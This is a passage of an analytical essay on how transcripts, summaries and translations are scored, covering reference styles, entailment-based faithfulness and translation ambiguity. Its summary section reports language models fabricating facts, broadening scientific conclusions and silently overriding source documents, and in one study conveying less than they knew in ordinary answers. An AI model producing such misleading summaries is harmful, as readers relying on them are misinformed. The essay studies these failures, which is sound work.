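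All three kinds together covered just under 30% of the differences, according to McNamara, del Río Fernández and colleagues (2024), in *Style-agnostic evaluation of ASR using multiple reference transcripts*. The rest could be other choices of style, typing errors or mishearings, which the tests can't separate. Professionals clearly produce very different transcripts of the same interview, but this study can't show how often they heard different words.

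### Scoring against two references

McNamara and colleagues, who work at Rev, tried to keep transcription style from affecting the score. They took 16 hours of American podcasts that already had verbatim transcripts and ordered a second set of transcripts, lightly edited for readability. They scored several recognizers against both sets. OpenAI's transcription service, which they ran in March 2024, and the two modes of Rev's recognizer had the following word error rates.

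| Recognizer | Verbatim reference | Edited reference | Either accepted | Only where both agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11.21% | 9.62% | 5.45% | 4.43% |
| Rev, verbatim mode | 8.03% | 12.33% | 5.43% | 4.35% |
| Rev, edited mode | 12.47% | 7.06% | 5.24% | 4.29% |

OpenAI's error rate falls by about half when the scorer accepts either transcript. The effect of style is even clearer in Rev's two modes. Switching modes moves the score by four or five points against each reference alone, in opposite directions, but the modes are only 0.06 points apart on the words that both human transcripts share. A customer who saw only the verbatim column would think the edited mode was much worse at recognizing speech.

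Developers often try to remove differences in style by deleting fillers, stutters, repeated words and phrases like "you know" from both the reference transcript and the model's output before scoring. When McNamara and colleagues did this with the verbatim reference, OpenAI's error rate fell only from 11.21% to 9.23%. The deletion rules missed, for example, longer repetitions and stretches where people talked over each other.

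Their own method lines up the two human transcripts and joins them into a network that forks wherever they differ. The scorer then looks for the route through the network that is closest to the recognizer's output:

score = the lowest WER(output, r) for any route r

Suppose the two references for the tenant's remark are "I- I told him, um, I ain't never signed nothing" and "I told him I never signed anything". A route through the network can keep or drop "I-", "um" and "ain't", and can end in "nothing" or "anything". That makes 16 routes, only two of which people wrote. The scorer would also accept "I told him I ain't never signed anything" as perfect, though neither transcriber wrote it. The newspaper that printed the panel on race relations made a similar mixture when it corrected some of JM's grammar but kept his "ain't". Such mixtures may not matter to a developer who only wants to know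 whether a recognizer caught the words, but they matter a good deal if the question is how the transcript presents the speaker.

The method also makes a lower score almost inevitable, because adding a route can lower the minimum but never raise it. (In another of their tests, one recognizer scored worse with two references than with either alone. McNamara and colleagues explain that it had output a long stretch of text that no one said, and that their program doesn't always find the best route.) So the fall from 9.62% to 5.45% doesn't prove that all the difference was style. If a transcriber misheard a word and the recognizer made the same mistake, the scorer now counts it as correct. And if the edited transcript left out one of two people who spoke at once, a recognizer that also left that person out gets no penalty.

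Counting only the shared words removes the mixtures, but it may leave only the easiest speech. The shared words make up about 93% of the total for OpenAI's service on the podcasts. Calculated from the published totals, the service's error rate on the remaining 7% was roughly 19%, even though the scorer accepted either version there. Those passages may have been less clear, or there may have been more than two reasonable ways to write them. Either way, a score that leaves them out overstates the recognizer's accuracy.

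A smaller concern is that Rev wrote the paper and its own transcribers made the references, which probably favors its recognizer slightly. But the paper also reports a result that Rev had no commercial reason to want. On a second set of recordings, of company earnings calls, one of Rev's modes did best against each reference alone, but OpenAI's service did best when the scorer accepted either transcript, with an error rate of 4.50% against 5.29% for the better Rev mode.

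### Telling a recognizer which style to use

Developers could also avoid the mismatch by making the recognizer write in the style of the reference. Wagner and colleagues tested this in a July 2026 paper. They began with pairs of references, one verbatim and one clean, that contain the same content words. The two references differ by 3.7% WER for TED-LIUM, a collection of TED talks, and by 12.1% for AMI, a collection of recorded meetings, where people hesitate and restart more. Whisper's WER on the TED talks is 5.7% or 7.3%, depending on which reference the scorer uses.

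The researchers estimated how much of Whisper's reported error is style by counting the content words in the clean reference that were missing from its output and subtracting this rate from the WER. This gave their 60% figure for the meetings, which is better treated as an upper limit. A word that Whisper adds doesn't remove any content word from the output, so the subtraction counts invented text as style, along with every "um". GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, made the clean references for the meetings by editing the verbatim ones, so no human transcriber wrote them, as with the mixtures in the podcast study.

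That editing included removing false starts and keeping only the speaker's correction. If the tenant said "I signed- I never signed it", the clean version would be "I never signed it". A lawyer for the landlord would want to see the first two words, though many readers would call removing them a matter of style.

Wagner and colleagues added *style tags* to Whisper, which are new symbols placed before the first word of the transcript. Whisper relies on the preceding text as well as the audio, so the tag influences everything it writes. During training, the researchers paired the same recording sometimes with its verbatim transcript and a "verbatim" tag, and sometimes with its clean transcript and an "intended" tag. Because the audio was identical, the model could only use the tag to determine which version to write. After training, the user selects the transcript style by choosing the tag.

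Some training transcripts mark hesitations but not coughs or laughter. If these shared a general "verbatim" tag with transcripts that mark all three, a model would sometimes be trained to write "[cough]" and sometimes to ignore a cough. Wagner and colleagues therefore used separate tags for hesitations and for sounds such as coughs, and gave each recording only the tags that its transcript could support.

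They first trained only the new symbols and left the rest of Whisper unchanged. All the verbatim training data were in English, but the model's F1 score also rose in German, from 10% to 79%. This score combines the share of real disfluencies that the model wrote down with the share of its reported disfluencies that were real. Whisper could apparently detect hesitations all along, and needed a signal to write them down. So when an ordinary recognizer leaves out an "um", we can't conclude that it failed to detect it.

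After further training of the part of Whisper that writes the text, the model's German score reached 94% with the tags but was only 60% without them. Adding more verbatim transcripts isn't a substitute for tags. In another experiment, untagged models were inconsistent when 15% to 85% of their training transcripts were verbatim, while tagged models scored around 80% whatever the mixture.

The tags also made the output more stable. A recognizer can build several candidate transcripts at once and keep the most probable. Wagner and colleagues generated ten candidates for each clip and measured how many characters differed between the two least similar. Whisper's candidates were identical for clear read speech. For meeting speech with hesitations, they differed by 15.1%, compared with 8.1% for the new model with the verbatim tag and 11.2% with the intended tag. The extra training may account for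 part of this improvement. The remaining variation suggests uncertainty about some of the words, as well as about which hesitations to write.

Wagner and colleagues work at nyra labs, the company that developed the model, and they recorded the 202 German test sentences themselves. *InterView-C* (Schrottenbacher, Hammerla and colleagues, 2026) provides an outside check. It tested nine recognizers on 27 German survey interviews in which both people appeared as avatars in virtual reality. In verbatim mode, the nyra labs model transcribed 64% to 78% of the filled pauses, while none of the others transcribed more than 30%. The tag therefore works on real interviews too, though less well than in the company's own test.

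The intended mode missed more of the interviewees' short answers than verbatim mode did. Its error rate was 13.8%, against 12.8% in verbatim mode, even though the scorers had removed filled pauses and cut-off words from both sides of the comparison. In Wagner and colleagues' English results, the model also dropped 2.7% of the words it should have kept when given the intended tag, compared with 0.8% without any tag. A user who asks for a clean transcript may therefore lose some real words as well as the "ums".

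Like Fraser's listeners, the model has suggested words as well as the audio when it puts hesitations back into a clean transcript. Wagner and colleagues tested this on recordings with rare technical words and names. The model got 6.8% of these right from the audio alone, but 96.1% when it also had the transcript. They had trained it to copy the supplied words, which is useful if the transcript is correct. They didn't test it with wrong transcripts, but it would presumably copy many of the mistakes.

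### A different winner for each style

A recognizer's design can favor one style of transcript even if nobody chose it. Toyin and colleagues ran eleven recognizers on 3,430 clips from interviews with people who stutter. They scored each system against a verbatim transcript and a transcript of what the speaker meant to say. The table shows three of the strongest systems and the three weakest.

| Recognizer | Verbatim WER (rank) | Intended WER (rank) |
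|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA CTC | 17.20% (1) | 27.43% (5) |
| NVIDIA Canary | 21.95% (2) | 13.85% (1) |
| Whisper large-v3 | 25.01% (3) | 16.13% (2) |
| SpeechBrain Streaming | 42.81% (9) | 47.08% (9) |
| SpeechBrain Transformer | 62.13% (10) | 72.60% (10) |
| SpeechBrain CRDNN | 66.04% (11) | 72.76% (11) |

The system that ranks first for verbatim transcripts ranks fifth for transcripts of what the speaker meant to say. So a speech therapist should choose it over Canary, and someone dictating an article should choose Canary, as the purpose view predicts.

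Toyin and colleagues explain the difference by how the systems produce text. A recognizer trained by the CTC method works mainly from the sound at each moment and makes little use of the words it has already written. If a speaker says the start of a word three times, the recognizer tends to write it three times. Canary and Whisper use the words so far to predict what comes next, so they tend to leave out repetitions and produce a fluent sentence. The explanation is plausible, though the systems also differ in size and to some extent in training data.

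The three weakest systems keep the same rank on both lists. Changing the reference matters when a user is choosing between good recognizers, but it doesn't make a bad one competitive.

The strong systems also make mistakes that would give the therapist the wrong sounds and the person dictating the wrong message. One speaker meant to say "I had therapy" and repeated parts of the sentence several times. Canary wrote "I had the tape, the tape, the repeat." The CTC system, scored as a verbatim transcriber, ended its version with "they they a rapi".

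### The errors that remain

No evaluation removes stylistic differences completely, but several remove enough to show that many errors remain. The table gives each study's lowest reported error rate after matching the styles or leaving most stylistic differences out of the score. For the TED talks, it gives Whisper's rate of missing content words.

| Recordings | How the researchers dealt with style | Error left |
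|---|---|---|
| TED talks | Counted only missing content words | 3.8% |
| English sentences with hesitations, read in a studio | Verbatim output against a verbatim reference | 4.0% |
| American podcasts | Counted only words on which two transcripts agreed | 4.3% |
| German survey interviews | Removed fillers and cut-off words | 8.0% |
| Interviews with people who stutter | Intended output against an intended reference | 13.9% |
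| The same interviews | Verbatim output against a verbatim reference | 17.2% |

These rates come from different measures, so the order of the rows is only a rough guide to difficulty. Some of the remaining errors are differences in style. For example, Toyin and colleagues' scoring penalizes Whisper for writing "20 percent" where the reference has "twenty percent". But Whisper also turned "you're a bully" into "your your bullet", and no instruction about fillers, dialect or numbers would fix that error.

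References can hide errors as well as create them. Schrottenbacher and colleagues' annotators corrected a machine's draft, as Harrington and colleagues had done, so they risked hearing what was already on the page, as Fraser describes. For 418 words, the reference matches that draft and no other recognizer, while most of the other recognizers agree on a different word. Some of these are probably mistakes the annotators missed. Each recording had only one annotator, so nobody can check how often two would have agreed.

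Errors that are wrong in any transcription style are the best evidence for the view that a recording fixes what was said. Any honest reader would count them as errors, and people can usually confirm this by checking the audio, or the script if there is one. The purpose view explains most of the other evidence, including why two good reference transcripts can disagree by 12% and why the best recognizer depends on the user. The claim that every transcript takes a side is weaker as a claim about words, but the pattern of mistakes gives it some support. Court reporters fell well short of their required standard with African American English, and recognizers did much worse on people who stutter than on TED talks. A transcript can disadvantage these speakers even if nobody who made it intended to.

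In the German interviews, every recognizer missed at least 13% of the single-word lines. Most of these lines were answers such as "ja", "nein" or a number on a scale, so a survey researcher who loses one loses the whole response. Scoring these lines still required a decision about what counts as a word. The main scoring method removed "mhm" as a filled pause, but a person who says it in reply to a yes-or-no question may well be answering.

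## Can a summary be sorted into faithful or unfaithful?

A scorer can line a transcript up with a reference word by word. That doesn't work for a summary, which uses far fewer words than its source and often different ones, so researchers check its claims instead. On the standard definition, a summary is faithful if the source entails every sentence in it, and unfaithful otherwise. Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?*, write this as a function with two possible values:

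M(D, s) ∈ {faithful, unfaithful}

Here D is the source document, s is the summary and M is the person or model that judges the summary. The function can only return faithful or unfaithful, so it has no value for a summary that is partly right or that two careful readers would judge differently.

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) turned this idea into a test that people can apply. A sentence s is *attributable* to a passage P if a "generic hearer" would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, that "According to P, s". Suppose a passage says that George Harrison was born on February 25, 1943, and that his first solo album was released in November 1968. A hearer can agree that, according to the passage, Harrison was 25 when the album came out, even though the passage never gives his age.

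Rashkin and colleagues acknowledge that the generic hearer is an idealization. In another of their examples, a passage gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and annotators must check the sentence that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. A hearer has to add the numbers and also know that these three films make up the trilogy, and not everyone knows that. For their tests, the researchers trained nine annotators in Hyderabad, had five people rate each output and took the majority view. Annotators could set aside a source that required expert knowledge. This probably made the ratings more consistent, but it removed some of the cases in which hearers differ most.

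### What the reader already knows

Hearers disagree in the same way about the summary that reported Jack Nicklaus's six green jackets as six Masters wins. Ding and colleagues handle such cases by separating the document, D, from general world knowledge, E. For a summary sentence s, they write D ⊨ s for "D entails s" and ¬s for "s is false", and they give each sentence one of these labels.

| Label | In symbols | Example | Share of sentences |
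|---|---|---|---|
| Explicitly-Supported | D ⊨ s, and D contains an equivalent of every event, relation and state in s | A close paraphrase | 61% |
| Implicitly-Supported | D ⊨ s, but some part of s has no direct equivalent in D | The article mentions an earlier championship awarded without bidding. The summary adds that this is "not the first time". | 13% |
| Contradicting | D ⊨ ¬s | The article has José Aldo defending a title for the eighth time. The summary gives the defense to his opponent. | about 3% |
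| Fabricated | D ⊭ s, D ⊭ ¬s and E ∪ D ⊭ s | Five holes-in-one by several golfers equaled a record. The summary credits one golfer's two. | 12% |
| Out-Dependent | D ⊭ s, but E ∪ D ⊨ s | Six green jackets become six Masters wins. | 9% |
| Ambiguous | The label depends on how one reads s or D | A factory moved "due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The year may date the protests or the move. | under 1% |

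The few remaining sentences state no facts. The shares come from 2,044 sentences in 412 summaries by various language models. Two graduate students labeled the sentences. They had to find and cite a reliable web page that supplied the missing fact to call a sentence Out-Dependent, and give evidence from the document and explain their reasoning to call it unfaithful. Five language models then checked the labels outside the two doubtful categories, and the students reviewed every label that any model flagged.

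About 6% of GPT-5's sentences were unfaithful (contradicting or fabricated), compared with 3% for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 32% for the much smaller Qwen3-8B. But another 16% were Out-Dependent or Ambiguous. GPT-5's error rate would be 6% if a judge accepted all of those sentences and 22% if the judge accepted none. So the rule about outside knowledge can affect the score more than the plain errors do.

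The Out-Dependent label makes this visible, but it covers two different things. One is outside knowledge that readers need to understand the text, such as what the green jacket means. The other is extra facts that don't help anyone understand the article, such as the "2016" in Maynez and colleagues' example, which a summarizer added to its summary of an article about London's mayoral race. Formally, E ∪ D entails every well-known truth, so a golf summary that ended with "Paris is the capital of France" would get the same label as the one about the Masters.

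According to *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), human writers more often add outside material on purpose to give context, while models more often make things up. Scoring that counts every addition as an error therefore puts human summaries at a disadvantage. Ding and colleagues' labels help separate the two kinds of addition, because a made-up claim normally has no support in E either.

Logic doesn't fix the boundary between D and E. Ding and colleagues leave knowledge of the language out of E, so a judge may always use a dictionary. A golf fan could argue that "collected his sixth green jacket" is an idiom for winning a sixth Masters, which would make the summary a paraphrase. The framework also assumes that the document and the world never conflict. If an article gives the wrong year for an election, E and D contradict each other, and in standard logic a contradiction entails everything.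 Any invented claim that the article doesn't rule out would then count as Out-Dependent. Real documents do contain mistakes, and *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) studies models that silently override a document when they summarize it.

Automatic judges have trouble with the same boundary. The models that Ding and colleagues tested as judges mostly labeled Out-Dependent sentences as supported, possibly because they drew on background knowledge that the source didn't contain. They did better on clear cases. The best system, GPT-5 with access to the relevant web pages, caught 72% of the unfaithful sentences, and less than 4% of its Explicitly-Supported labels were wrong.

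Rates for models from 2026 come from another test, by the company Vectara. Vectara designed its current version to be hard even for leading models. In March 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a rate of 10.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 one of 10.6%, according to Intelligibberish's *The Hallucination Showdown* (2026). These figures look worse than GPT-5's 6%, but they count summaries that contain invented information, while the 6% counts sentences. Ding and colleagues' summaries have five sentences on average. If each sentence has a 6% chance of being unfaithful, independently of the others, then the share of summaries with at least one unfaithful sentence is

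1 − 0.94⁵ ≈ 27%

It is fair to assume independence here, since Ding and colleagues found that one unfaithful sentence does little to predict whether the next is unfaithful. The measured rate also depends on the judge and the documents. The ranking in the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) gives rates from 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.7% for Qwen2.5-72B. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is at 16.1%, although its predecessor had the fewest unfaithful sentences in Ding and colleagues' sample.

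### Sentences with two readings

Some summary sentences can't be classed as simply faithful or unfaithful, even by a judge who knows exactly which facts to use. Koupaee and colleagues give the example of a news article in which Angela Merkel, then chancellor of Germany, said that the times when Europe could completely depend on others were on the way out. The article mentions both Donald Trump's refusal to recommit to the Paris climate deal and "Brexit Britain". In the summary, Merkel spoke "after US President Donald Trump's comments on climate change and Brexit".

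| Reading | What Merkel's remark followed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| after [Trump's comments on climate change] and [Brexit] | Trump's comments, and Brexit itself | Faithful |
| after Trump's comments on [climate change and Brexit] | Comments by Trump on both subjects | Unfaithful, because the article has no comments by Trump on Brexit |

Koupaee and colleagues call a summary ambiguous only if it has several plausible readings in light of the document and these lead to different verdicts on whether it is faithful. Professional linguists checked 770 summary sentences about council meetings, and two experts made the final decision on each. In total, 131 sentences (17%) were ambiguous. Ding and colleagues had put the figure below 1%.

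Most of the gap probably comes from what each team counts. Koupaee and colleagues list sixteen types of ambiguity, and some have little to do with wording. In one of their examples, a boy's parents rescue him from a pit, and the summary adds that they "jumped in". Ding and colleagues would presumably treat that as a question of support. Only 29% of the 131 cases depend on the meaning of the words, and those cases make up about 5% of all the sentences. The sources also differ, since people at a council meeting speak less carefully than journalists write.

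A single reader often won't notice an ambiguity. Researchers asked one language model 41 times whether a summary was faithful and treated a close split in its answers as a sign of ambiguity. This method had a balanced accuracy of 52%, where guessing gets 50%. They reached 71% by having models debate, with half starting from the position that the summary was faithful and half from the opposite position, and then having another model assess whether both sides had sound arguments. Removing the ambiguous sentences also brought automatic verdicts closer to the human ones, so ambiguity caused some of the disagreement that researchers had attributed to poor judges.

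Ambiguity is a weaker objection to the two-way definition than outside knowledge, because the writer can usually avoid ambiguity. For example, "After Brexit and Trump's comments on climate change" is faithful on any reading and is no longer than the original. A rule could require a sentence to be faithful on every reasonable reading, which the Merkel summary would fail.

When a source is ambiguous, a summarizer can often avoid choosing the wrong meaning by keeping the original wording. Ding and colleagues describe an article in which Turkey insists that a Russian jet ignored warnings to leave "its airspace". A summary changed this to "Syrian airspace", which is right only if "its" doesn't refer to Turkey.

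### One bad sentence among good ones

The definition requires the source to support every sentence in the summary. Suppose the tenant tells the housing officer about moving in last March and paying the rent in cash, and denies signing a lease. A three-sentence summary might read as follows.

| Sentence | Score |
|---|---|
| The tenant moved in last March. | 1 |
| The tenant pays the rent in cash. | 1 |
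| The tenant admits signing a lease. | 0 |

The strict rule takes the lowest score, min(1, 1, 0) = 0, so the summary is unfaithful. The average is 0.67, which a judge might round up to "faithful". *Averaging Bias*, an August 2026 study, examines whether the strict rule or the average better describes the labels researchers use to test summarizers. Most test sets have one label for each whole summary, and their users assume the labels follow the strict rule.

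The researchers had five language models score every sentence in four test sets, then measured how closely each summary's lowest score and average score tracked its existing label. If raters are strict, calling a summary unfaithful whenever any sentence is, and the models make no mistakes, the lowest score matches the label perfectly. The average does worse under the same conditions. For three-sentence summaries in which each sentence has an 80% chance of being faithful, the study's formula gives it a correlation of 0.89 with the label. So if the average tracks the labels at least as well as the lowest score does, the raters probably weren't strict. Model mistakes make this inference less certain, because wrongly flagging one faithful sentence can reduce the lowest score to zero. The researchers calculated how many such mistakes the method can tolerate.

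They also looked for summaries labeled "faithful" even though all five models flagged at least one sentence, and checked a sample of those sentences by hand.

| Test set | Models for which the average tracked the label better | "Faithful" summaries with a sentence that all five models rejected | Rejected sentences that were really unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 3 of 5 | 2% | 10 of 13 |
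| AggreFact-Other | 5 of 5 | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 3 of 5 | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 5 of 5 | 14% | 24 of 27 |

The two sets with uniform results are the least suitable for studying human judgment. HaluEval assumes that a news site's own summaries are faithful and uses ChatGPT to write unfaithful versions. Because nobody judged the summaries individually, the labels can be wrong, and they can't show how people weigh one bad sentence against several good ones. In AggreFact-Other, the person who checked a random sample couldn't judge 54% of the sentences, often because software had cut the text into fragments.

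AggreFact-CNN is hard to interpret for other reasons. Some of its labels come from annotators who marked individual errors, and a summary with any marked error counts as unfaithful. When a "faithful" label from this process is wrong, the annotators must have missed an error, because they didn't judge the summary as a whole. All five models' measured error rates on this set are within the method's limit, but their margins of error extend beyond it.

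A further analysis in the same study is more convincing because it uses verdicts that people gave on single sentences. The researchers split more than 10,000 sentences into small claims, about five per sentence, and repeated the comparison. The average tracked the human verdicts better for every model on both sets of data. All five models rejected some claim in 14% of the sentences that people had called faithful in one set and 10% in the other. The researchers checked ten of these sentences from each set and confirmed four errors in the first and five in the second. In one, the summary reports unanimous support, but the meeting's chair had declared only that "the ayes have it". These samples are tiny, but they suggest that about one in twenty sentences that people called faithful contains an error.

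So people overlook errors in text that is mostly right, but it is less certain that they average the accuracy of its claims. Either way, the strict rule is clear, and raters can follow it better if they check one claim at a time.

Failing a summary for one unfaithful sentence may not be a good rule, because it gets harsher as summaries get longer. If 98% of a model's sentences are faithful, about 6% of its three-sentence summaries will fail, but 26% of its fifteen-sentence summaries will. The rule also treats all errors alike. One confirmed error in AggreFact-CNN was the line "CLICK HERE for all the latest Manchester United news", left over from a web page, which fails a summary just as the false sentence about the tenant's signature does. Averaging the sentence scores has the same problem, because the tenant's summary scores 0.67 whichever of its sentences is wrong.

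### True sentences that mislead

The tests so far apply only to what a summary contains. Suppose the tenant goes on to tell the housing officer, "Then he showed me the lease, and that's my signature on it. I forgot." Someone summarizes the interview like this:

"The tenant denied signing anything. The man then produced the lease."

Both sentences follow from the interview, neither is ambiguous, and checking them requires no outside knowledge. The summary therefore gets a perfect score under the strict rule. Yet most readers would conclude that the tenant still denies signing, when the tenant has just admitted it.

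No definition of faithfulness based only on entailment can catch omissions. Under such a definition, deleting a sentence can never make a faithful summary unfaithful, because the source still entails every sentence that remains. Even an empty summary is perfectly faithful. Ding and colleagues similarly instruct automatic judges to let a summary be weaker or less certain than its source, but not stronger.

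Rashkin and colleagues' guidelines add a requirement that their formal test doesn't contain. Annotators had to reject an output that was misleadingly worded or "missing important context", and they had to decide for themselves which context was important. Under the formal test alone, the statement about the tenant would pass, because a hearer would surely agree that, according to the interview, the tenant denied signing anything.

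Leaving out part of a sentence can have a different effect. "The drug lowered blood pressure in men under 50" doesn't entail "The drug lowers blood pressure", so a summarizer who drops the qualification has made a claim that the source doesn't support. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, looked for changes of this kind in 4,900 summaries by ten language models. They counted a conclusion as generalized if it had any of three features:

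- It describes a whole category without a number or quantity, as in "parental warmth is protective".
- It reports a result in the present tense.
- It recommends an action.

Of 100 abstracts from medical journals, 20 already had a generalized conclusion. The models' summaries of the same abstracts had more.

| Model | Summaries with a generalized conclusion, plain request | The same, when told not to introduce inaccuracies |
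|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Most of the changes broadened the conclusion. With the plain request, ChatGPT-4o broadened it in 48 summaries and narrowed it in 3. Asking for accuracy made the results worse for every model in the table except Claude. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the instruction may have been like telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, though they haven't tested this.

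They also compared three models' summaries of 100 full medical articles with summaries by experts at *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a generalized conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts', which didn't differ significantly from the articles. People can evidently write short summaries without broadening the claims, at least when they are specialists writing for specialists.

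These overgeneralizations vary in severity. One abstract concluded that two doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. It left out the doses and the time limit, and added a claim about safety that wasn't in the conclusion. Another abstract reported that weight-loss surgery "was associated" with fewer cancers among adults with obesity, and DeepSeek changed "was" to "is". Both count as overgeneralizations, though the second would mislead few readers.

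Grawitch makes the related point in *AI Overgeneralizes Science* that the result depends on a very specific definition. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that broad claims can be justified, and they didn't check which of these were justified. They reply that a user who asks only for a summary should get the scope of the original. That standard is reasonable, but the rates then measure how often the models changed the scope, and many of those changes may be harmless.

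The generic hearer is a problem for summaries too. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025) found that laypeople, scientists and language models differ in how they interpret sentences such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events". Someone who takes this to mean "statins reduced events in the people studied" would accept it as a summary of a trial, but someone who takes it to mean that statins work for nearly everybody would not. In the published version, Peters and colleagues caution that their ratings can't fully separate how broad people thought a claim was from whether they believed the finding would hold more widely.

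Later work has found similar problems with different methods. *Faithful by Design* (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarize records of clinical trials, and scored the summaries separately for unsupported claims and for selective reporting, with higher scores being better. Unsupported claims were the worst problem, with an average score of 1.55. Selective reporting scored 2.71, and the summaries tended to present results favorably. The scores were similar whether the summary was for patients or another audience.

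*Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) tested newer models on a related task by asking them about 40 research questions that nobody had yet studied. When asked to judge whether the questions were open, GPT-6 Astra was right about 98% of them, but its ordinary answers plainly said so only 8% of the time. The answers overstated what related papers had established. The models recognized most of these overstatements when they checked the full papers separately. An answer assembled from the model's own judgment and those checks clearly said the question was open 95% of the time. So at least in this task, the models usually had the right information but didn't convey it in their ordinary answers.

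### Can a written rule make the target exact?

Giving the judge a more detailed rule would settle most of these disputes. For example, a housing office and a sports website might adopt different rules for their summaries.

| What the rule has to settle | Housing office | Sports website |
|---|---|---|
| Facts from outside the source | Not allowed | Allowed if a reliable source confirms them |
| A sentence with two readings | Must be faithful on both | Must be faithful on the likelier one |
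| One unsupported claim | The summary fails | The summary fails if the claim changes a result |
| What somebody claims | Must stay attributed to the speaker | Can stand as fact if the speaker is named |
| What the summary must include | Anything that changes the answer to "Did the tenant sign?" | The result |

A summary can credit Nicklaus with six Masters wins under the website's rule but not under the housing office's, because the article doesn't explain the jacket. Neither verdict depends on how much the judge knows about golf. Once someone chooses a rule about outside facts, whether a particular sentence follows it usually isn't a matter of choice.

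Whether outside facts are allowed changes the verdict on only 9% of the sentences in Ding and colleagues' sample. The document alone supported 74%, and about 15% were unfaithful either way.

However, a rule that suits one kind of document may be wrong for another. Ding and colleagues let a summary state the content of a quotation as fact if the document clearly identifies the quotation's source. This is convenient for news, but for the first version of the tenant's interview it would apparently allow "The tenant never signed", which presents one side's claim in a dispute as established fact.

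The rule also has to be specific. The prompts in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* include the instruction "report ONLY what the document states", but this doesn't settle whether the article states that Nicklaus won six Masters. *Averaging Bias* instructs the judge to reject a sentence when in doubt. This always produces a verdict, but two judges can be in doubt about different sentences.

Even detailed rules leave some room for judgment and error. Annotators for Koupaee et al. used a list of sixteen types of ambiguity, and their agreement on whether a sentence was ambiguous was about 0.73, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ding et al. thank a colleague for correcting dozens of mistakes in their labels. Such mistakes don't count against the rule, because the colleague could show that they were mistakes.

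Telling a summarizer the rule does not ensure that it complies. The models in Ding and colleagues' study were told to use only the passage, but 9% of their sentences still depended on outside facts. When Peters and Chin-Yee asked models for accuracy, the summaries became less accurate. These failures would be hard to describe if the models had no target.

Emphasis is the hardest part to specify, because "include everything important" isn't exact. A workable substitute is to list questions in advance and require that readers of the summary answer them as readers of the source would. The misleading summary of the tenant's interview fails this test because its readers would get the signature wrong. But whoever writes the list will base it on what they expect readers to need. If the housing office lists only questions about the lease, a summary can satisfy the rule and still leave out the tenant's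 complaint that the bedroom ceiling leaks. Spitale and Germani (2026) argue in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research* that the amount a summary leaves out matters less than whether readers can recover the missing context.

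## Can a translation keep everything in its source?

Translators often have to drop something from the source or add something to it, because languages differ in what their ordinary sentences express. A summary has to leave things out because it has to be short, but a translation can lose something even when it is as long as its source or longer.

| Source | Ordinary translation | What changes |
|---|---|---|
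| German "Meine Lehrerin ist nett" | English "My teacher is nice" | The German shows that the teacher is a woman, and the English doesn't. |
| Japanese "irasshaimashita" | English "came" | The Japanese verb expresses respect for the person who came, and the English verb doesn't. |
| Turkish "O yorgun" ("he or she is tired") | French "Il est fatigué" or "Elle est fatiguée" | The Turkish pronoun fits a man or a woman, and the French has to pick one. |

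In *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score*, Flamich, Vilar and colleagues (2025) call "My female teacher is nice" a fully accurate but unnatural translation of the German sentence. Its accuracy is debatable, because "female" draws attention to the teacher's gender, as if to contrast her with a male teacher, and the German doesn't do that. So a translator of this sentence alone either omits the gender or overemphasizes it. In a longer text, the translator can convey it by writing "she" in the next sentence.

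The loss of Japanese honorifics in English is harder to make up for later. Flamich and colleagues think a completely accurate English version would need unnatural-sounding paraphrases to spell out the social relation between the speakers. A translator working from English into Japanese must choose a level of politeness that the English doesn't specify.

### When the source leaves something open

Translators can also go wrong by being more definite than the source. Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026), in *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, give the example "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected." The proposal could be either man's. They argue that a translation should preserve such an ambiguity if the target language can do so naturally. French can, because "sa proposition" also fits either man. A French version that named Mohan as the owner would add a claim that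 isn't in the source, unless the surrounding text supported it.

The Turkish sentence is different, because French has no equally natural way to leave the gender open. A translator could write "Cette personne est fatiguée" ("This person is tired"), but a whole novel in that style would be very strange. Gain and colleagues conclude that when the target language requires a choice, several translations can be equally compatible with the source. A human reference of "Elle est fatiguée" shows only what one translator chose, so a scorer shouldn't count "Il est fatigué" as an error.

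Common scoring software seems to depend more on the reference translation than on the source. One such program, COMET, scores a translation using both. Gain and colleagues took good translations and swapped in an unrelated source or an unrelated reference. For German to English, the average score was 0.89 with the right inputs, 0.85 with the wrong source and 0.43 with the wrong reference. Across all the languages they tested, changing the reference affected the score more than ten times as much, on average, as changing the source. A system that happens to pick the same gender as the reference will therefore probably score better, even if the source supports either gender.

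It isn't always obvious whether a language forces a choice. Zahraei and Emami (2025), in *Translate With Care*, have a Finnish example about a Muslim king and a Christian queen, followed by a sentence saying that "hän" is helpful and kind. "Hän" means "he" or "she", and nothing shows which of the two it refers to. English "they" would be neutral, but here it could mean both of them. Zahraei and Emami settled on "One is helpful and kind", and accept that such wording can be less fluent. ("One of them is helpful and kind" sounds better, though it may suggest that the other isn't.)

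They retrained a small translation model on examples of this kind, and it translated 88% of their test sentences correctly. A 2023 version of GPT-4 translated 35% correctly, mostly sentences where context determines the gender. But retraining made the small model slightly worse at translating ordinary text.

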